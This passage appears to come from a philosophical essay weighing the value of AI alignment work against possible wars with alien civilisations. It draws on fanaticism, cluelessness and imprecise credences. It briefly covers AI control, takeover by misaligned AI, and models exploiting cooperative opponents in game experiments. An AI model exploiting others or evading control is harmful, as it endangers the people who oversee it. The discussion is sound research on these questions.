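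Developers can change how a model responds to threats, but doing so can also affect its other behaviour. Oesterheld and colleagues also tested their money-burning surrogate goal in 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. Training on examples changed the models' choices by roughly 9 percentage points on average, even though the goal was meant to matter only when someone made a threat. The procedure with three separate prompts changed them by 1 to 5 points. That procedure is a set of instructions around the model, so a successor would have it only if someone added it again. The experiments also used models from 2023 and 2024, which much more capable systems have since replaced.

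The best evidence that such traits carry over from one model to the next is Payne's comparison of the nuclear games with an earlier study. In 2025, Payne and a colleague analysed nearly 32,000 decisions by older models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results. Payne saw striking parallels in the nuclear games, which suggests that a company's training methods may give successive models similar habits. But these models were only about a generation apart, and the same companies had built both generations. An AI that redesigned itself for hundreds of millions of years would have far more opportunities to lose such habits and far more ability to remove unwanted ones.

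## How much weight does such speculation deserve?

Today's AI agents are a poor guide to how distant civilizations would behave, but nobody has a better one. Alignment is worth G + K, the baseline gap plus the conflict term, and any estimate of K is largely a guess. People who agree about everything so far may still disagree about how to treat K. They could add their best estimate of it to G, set it to zero, refuse to give it a single value, or discount it because it is so speculative.

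### Counting it in full

Leaving K out of the sum has the same effect as setting it to exactly zero, which is a more precise estimate than you would expect from someone who claims to know nothing about the subject. If your best estimate of K is −0.3, leaving it out gives alignment a higher expected value than you think it has.

The difficulty comes from extreme possibilities. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that an aligned civilization's wars would do damage of a trillion, where 1 is the loss of an entire aligned future. This alone contributes −1,000 to K, so a baseline gap of 1 hardly matters. But there may also be a one-in-a-billion chance that an unaligned civilization's wars would do damage of two trillion, which contributes +2,000. The sign of K then depends on how these two probabilities compare, and nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance of such a war from a one-in-ten-billion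 chance.

Fanaticism, in the philosophical sense, is preferring a tiny probability of enormous value to the guarantee of a modest amount. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) also applies the term to making significant sacrifices to lower the chance of an extremely bad outcome very slightly. Some arguments about the long-term future come close to this. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) cites a calculation by Bostrom that gives a 1% credence to the larger estimates of how many people could ever live. On that calculation, reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives.

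Fanaticism is hard to avoid, however. Suppose you are certain to save one galaxy, and someone offers to make the prize ten times as large if you reduce your chance of winning by 1% of its current value. This looks like a good trade, and so does every later trade on the same terms. After 2,000 of them, your chance of saving anything is less than one in 500 million.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of such choices has at least one of three unpleasant features: it recommends gambles like this one, it lets you pass up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or it gives up transitivity, the principle that an option better than a second one must also be better than anything the second one beats. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, adds that people who avoid fanaticism must let their ranking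 of options depend on remote events that their choices don't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* proposes an intermediate position that lets people have no settled preference between the gamble and the sure thing.

Much of the conflict term can be taken seriously without fanaticism, because the probabilities involved aren't tiny. In the earlier examples, war followed 5% to 20% of contacts, and a one-in-twenty chance of extreme damage was enough to reverse the sign. Fanaticism becomes a problem for people who would let far less likely disasters decide the matter, or whose own work has only a minute chance of changing anything.

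The stakes may also be smaller than they look. *High risk, low reward* considers a simple model in which humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. If one century is worth v, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. With r at 20%, the future is worth only four times as much as one century. It becomes astronomically valuable only if the risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there, and the paper finds little support for assuming that it will.

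War with another civilization depends on the same assumption. At a 20% risk per century, the chance of surviving even 10,000 years is about one in five billion, and contact is probably much further off. Settling many stars might reduce the risk, since few disasters could reach them all. Anyone who doubts that it would has reason to lower their estimate of K more than their estimate of G, because a civilization could create a great deal of value before it met anyone.

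### Does the conflict term cancel out?

If you have no idea whether alignment makes these wars better or worse, you might treat the two as equally likely and set K to zero. Greaves defends this reasoning in some cases in *Cluelessness*. If you stop to help an old woman across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. This changes which children some of them conceive, and those children will affect everyone who comes later. One result might be an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But for every story in which helping her leads to the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does, so these possibilities don't change the expected value of helping.

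Effects that are equally likely to be good or bad still change what happens. If your choice has 10,000 such effects, each independent and one unit in size, the total will differ from zero by about 80 units on average, but you have no reason to expect it to be positive rather than negative.

Greaves's argument uses a principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal credence if your evidence favours none of them. The principle can give contradictory answers. If you know only that someone is about to take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf, dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives red a probability of one half, but listing ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves replies that a restricted version of the principle must still be true, because medicine and everyday reasoning depend on it, and that it clearly applies when each possibility has an exact counterpart.

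She calls cases like the old woman's "simple" cluelessness. In "complex" cluelessness, you have specific reasons to think that one act would have much better long-run effects, specific reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives may increase the population, although parents may respond by having fewer children. People also disagree about whether a larger population would be good. The arguments that the world is overpopulated and the arguments that it is underpopulated are not symmetrical, so they need not cancel out.

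Alignment's effect on conflict is a complex case. An aligned civilization might start fewer wars because it cares about its neighbours, but its enemies might create suffering to extort it. There is no reason for these separate mechanisms to be equally strong. Even if K is equally likely to be positive or negative, its expected value need not be zero. If K has a 50% chance of being +0.1 and a 50% chance of being −2, its expected value is −0.95, which cancels nearly all of a baseline gap of 1.

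*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes. If so, we may not be able to rely on indifference even in the case of the old woman.

You could still weigh the reasons and conclude that K is close to zero. Greaves allows that the correct response may be to settle on a credence by whatever means and then maximize expected value as usual. But the next good argument could change your estimate. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats this fragility as the distinctive feature of complex cases. If you have tossed a coin thousands of times and found it fair, your credence in heads is 50% and will stay there. Your credence that K is positive may also be 50%, but an afternoon's reading could move it to 30% or 70%.

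Greaves also notes that choosing a job, having children and going to war all involve complex cluelessness, yet most people make such decisions without becoming paralysed. This suggests that the discomfort people feel about distant effects may be excessive or have some other cause. One important difference is that people choosing a job can learn from how similar choices turned out for others, whereas nobody can look up how earlier civilizations fared.

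### When the estimates form a range

Mogensen considers it naive to express such deep uncertainty as a single number. The alternative is to have *imprecise* credences, represented by a set of probability functions that the evidence doesn't rule out. Each function gives its own expected value for an act, so the act has a range of expected values. Mogensen then applies the maximality rule, under which one act is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every function in the set.

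Suppose that G is 1 and reasonable estimates of K run from −0.1 to +0.1. Alignment is then worth between 0.9 and 1.1, compared with 0 for doing nothing. It is better on every estimate, so you don't need to know K more precisely.

If the estimates run from −2 to +2 instead, alignment is worth between −1 and 3. On the maximality rule, it is then neither better nor worse than doing nothing, nor are the two equally good. If they were equally good, a small bonus would make alignment better. But adding 0.1 to its value only moves the range to between −0.9 and 3.1, which still includes both negative and positive values.

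Greaves and Mogensen discuss several rules for choosing with imprecise credences. The table compares them with simply using the midpoint of the range.

| Rule | K from −0.1 to +0.1 | K from −2 to +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the midpoint of the range | Work on alignment | Work on alignment |
| Maximality: an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every estimate | Work on alignment | Either is permissible |
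| Restrictive rule: an act is permissible only if no alternative is better on any estimate | Work on alignment | Neither is permissible |
| Supervaluation: if the estimates disagree about what is permissible, there is no definite answer | Work on alignment | No definite answer |
| Worst case: choose the act with the highest minimum | Work on alignment | Do nothing |

Greaves thinks supervaluation best explains why complex cluelessness is so uncomfortable. On that view, you want to do what is permissible, but there is no definite fact about what that is. Mogensen objects to the worst-case rule because rationality may allow such extreme pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

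With G at 1, all five rules recommend alignment as long as no reasonable estimate of K is below −1. Whether any estimate is that low depends mostly on how much damage you think a war could do. If the probability of contact is 0.5 and war follows 15% of contacts for an aligned civilization and 12% for an unaligned one, K falls below −1 only if each war does more than about 67 times the damage of losing an aligned future. For someone who thinks G could be as low as 0.05, even the narrow range for K makes the sign of G + K indeterminate, because the sum could be −0.05.

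*Maximality* depends heavily on the most extreme estimates. It supports alignment if the estimates range from −0.99 to +0.99, but not if they range from −1.01 to +1.01. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that no sharp line separates plausible probabilities from implausible ones, so whether an extreme estimate belongs in the set may depend on an arbitrary choice. You could give less weight to estimates near the edge, but that would move back towards a weighted average, and the weights would need their own justification.

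The maximality rule also has trouble with sequences of choices. Mogensen describes an example by the philosopher Adam Elga that involves two bets on the same claim. The first pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, but if your credence in the claim is imprecise enough, the rule lets you decline each bet when it is offered and miss that gain.

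It may therefore help to judge projects together. Suppose alignment is worth 3 if K is +2 and −1 if K is −2. Suppose also that a second project, which would protect an aligned civilization from extortion, is worth nothing if K is +2 and 1.5 if K is −2. Together, the two projects are worth 3 if K is +2 and 0.5 if K is −2, so doing both is better than doing nothing on either estimate, while alignment alone is better only if K is +2.

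Mogensen claims only that the maximality rule is too plausible to rule out. Under the rule, work on risks from AI is probably optional, because nobody can observe whether it has its intended long-run effects. Mogensen is still inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual priorities are right, but knows of no compelling decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

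### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Using a range for K still means assuming that someone has thought of all the important ways alignment could affect conflict. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people are unaware of many possible consequences of their actions and can picture other consequences only vaguely. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both an AI that fills space with paperclips and one that leaves humans 1% of space.

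DiGiovanni gives each vague category a range of values, adds a catch-all category for everything else, and calls one strategy better than another only if it comes out ahead on every combination of estimates. One example concerns AI control, which means limiting the harm a possibly misaligned AI can do. The table shows two of the combinations, which differ only in the value of a future under benevolent humans.

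| Who or what shapes the future | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value, optimistic about benevolent humans | Value, pessimistic about benevolent humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that has disempowered humans | −2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Relatively benevolent humans | +1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Relatively malevolent humans | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected effect of the work | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

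The sign can also change if the work backfires. In another pair of estimates, AI control is worth +0.0005 if it lowers the probability of an AI takeover by half a percentage point, and −0.0045 if it raises the probability by the same amount, perhaps by making AI companies complacent.

Other civilizations add to the uncertainty. If nobody from Earth colonizes space, the value of the future may depend on what aliens do there. DiGiovanni also cites encounters with aliens as one reason to doubt that a future under humans would be better than one under misaligned AI.

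DiGiovanni made up the numbers to show how little there is to justify more precise ones. But the result depends on how wide the ranges are. If the lowest reasonable value for a future under benevolent humans were 1.5 instead of 0.2, and the table's other figures stayed the same, the work would be worth at least +0.0008. Critics can therefore reject the conclusion by defending narrower ranges. DiGiovanni quotes Greaves and MacAskill, who don't think any reasonable set of credences includes one on which reducing AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how badly such work could backfire.

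If DiGiovanni is right, concern for the welfare of everyone, however distant, gives no reason to prefer alignment work to doing nothing, and no reason to oppose it. As *Should you go with your best guess?* explains, we may lack grounds for calling an intervention good in expectation and also lack grounds for calling it bad or exactly neutral. People would then have to base their choice on other reasons, such as their obligations to people alive now.

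### Discounting speculative estimates

Statisticians often shrink an unreliable estimate towards a *prior*, which is what they would have expected before making the estimate. Suppose your prior for K is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of s, and your estimate has a typical error of e. The adjusted value is then:

adjusted K = estimated K × s² / (s² + e²)

If the estimate is −2, with an error of 3, and s is 0.5, the formula keeps less than 3% of the estimate, so the adjusted K is about −0.05 and alignment is worth 0.95. If s is 3, the formula keeps half of the estimate, so the adjusted K is −1 and alignment is worth nothing. The answer depends on how large you thought K could be before you made the estimate, and much of the disagreement is over that. Centring the prior on zero also assumes that the considerations for positive and negative values of K balance, which complex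 cluelessness puts in doubt.

The baseline gap, G, is speculative too. If G is 1 and K is −2, and you shrink both to a tenth, alignment is worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, which is still negative. Shrinking changes the conclusion only if G rests on better evidence than K. It probably does, because estimating K requires guesses about aliens and their wars as well as guesses about what Earth's civilization would do. This justifies shrinking K more than G, but it doesn't show how much more.

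You could instead look only at what alignment does for people in the coming decades, for which the evidence is better. But if you give everyone's welfare equal weight, you need a reason to leave most of it out. The philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that the effects of an act fade with time, which Smart compared to ripples on a pond. Greaves rejects this suggestion because even trivial acts change who will exist, and the number of people affected grows with each generation.

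One could also give welfare less weight simply because it comes later. Reducing its weight by one part in a million each year would make a war 200 million years away count for practically nothing. But it would also remove nearly all the value of settling distant galaxies, so G would shrink along with K. Mogensen quotes the philosopher John Broome as saying that most philosophers reject this kind of discounting.

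Ignoring probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million, has a different problem. Suppose ten million people could each reduce the risk of a disaster by one in a hundred million. Each would ignore their own contribution, even though together they could reduce the risk by ten percentage points.

Giving separate weight to people alive now is easier to defend, for example because we have special duties to them. Alignment could then be worth supporting for their sake even if its distant effects were indeterminate. This is a moral reason to base the decision on nearer effects, and it can hold even if K is very large.

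### What one reversal implies about others

Taking other civilizations into account can reverse the usual case for alignment. The discovery of one such consideration suggests that there are others.

By itself, the possibility of undiscovered considerations lowers confidence without changing the expected value. Suppose that alignment seems to be worth 1, and that four undiscovered considerations would each independently add or subtract 1 with equal probability. The expected value is still 1, but there is a 31% chance that the total is negative. Someone who maximizes expected value should still work on alignment, but should be less surprised if it turns out to be a mistake.

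The expected value does change if people discover favourable and unfavourable considerations at different rates. DiGiovanni points out that a bias towards action could lead people to think of reasons that make their projects look good, while some kinds of risk aversion could do the opposite. Personal interests and chance conversations also affect which ideas people come across. If each of the four undiscovered considerations had a 65% chance of being unfavourable, together they would lower the expected value of alignment by 1.2, to −0.2.

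Nobody knows whether the search for relevant arguments has been biased for or against alignment work overall. Alignment researchers may have overlooked reasons to doubt their work, but writers who enjoy surprising conclusions may have looked harder for arguments that reverse the case for alignment than for arguments that support it. DiGiovanni argues that not knowing the overall bias doesn't justify assuming that the biases cancel. Someone who maximizes expected value still has to choose a number for the overall bias, and zero is defensible if it reflects a judgment about how people have searched.

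### When research is worth more than a guess

Research is useful for a decision only if it could change that decision. With G at 1 and K between −0.1 and +0.1, alignment is better than doing nothing whatever K turns out to be, so research on K has no value for that choice. It could still help you choose between alignment and another project. If the other project is worth 1 and K is equally likely to be −0.1 or +0.1, learning K lets you choose the better project and raises expected value from 1 to 1.05.

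The possible gains are larger if K is equally likely to be −2 or +2. If you don't know which it is, working on alignment has an expected value of 1. If you could learn K first, you would work on alignment only if K were +2, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Learning K with certainty is therefore worth 0.5, half the expected value of working on alignment without knowing it.

Real research would be less reliable. The table shows how much a study is worth, depending on its probability of identifying the sign of K correctly.

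| Reliability | Value of alignment if the study finds K positive | Value of alignment if the study finds K negative | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 75% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.6 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 3 | −1 | 0.5 |

A study that is right 60% of the time is worthless for this decision, because working on alignment would still be the better choice even if the study found that K is negative. An unfavourable result could change the decision only if the study were right more than 75% of the time. That is a demanding standard for research on wars nobody has observed, although several studies with independent errors could meet it together.

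Waiting for the results may also reduce what alignment work can achieve. If the study is 90% reliable, waiting has an expected value of 1.3 without any such reduction, but starting at once is better if the reduction exceeds about 23%. Others could do the study while alignment work continues, so research on conflict is rarely a reason to stop that work altogether.

People with imprecise credences may not have a clear reason to do the research. DiGiovanni gives an example in which further thought leads you to an act that is better on every estimate than doing nothing, but not better on every estimate than what you would have done without that thought. By the standard of maximality, you had no reason to think further. DiGiovanni calls the picture oversimplified and leaves open that some other principle could justify the extra thought. Mogensen notes that maximality, oddly, also sometimes permits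 people to pay to avoid free information.

For people who do maximize expected value, learning how much damage a war could do is far more useful than refining estimates of the probability of contact. Better estimates of that probability would mainly change the size of K. If K is between −0.1 and +0.1 when the probability is 0.5, certain contact would only double that range, and alignment would still be worth at least 0.8. Learning how much damage a war could do could widen the range from ±0.1 to ±2. The most useful questions are therefore whether enemies could extort an aligned civilization, and how often they would carry out their threats.
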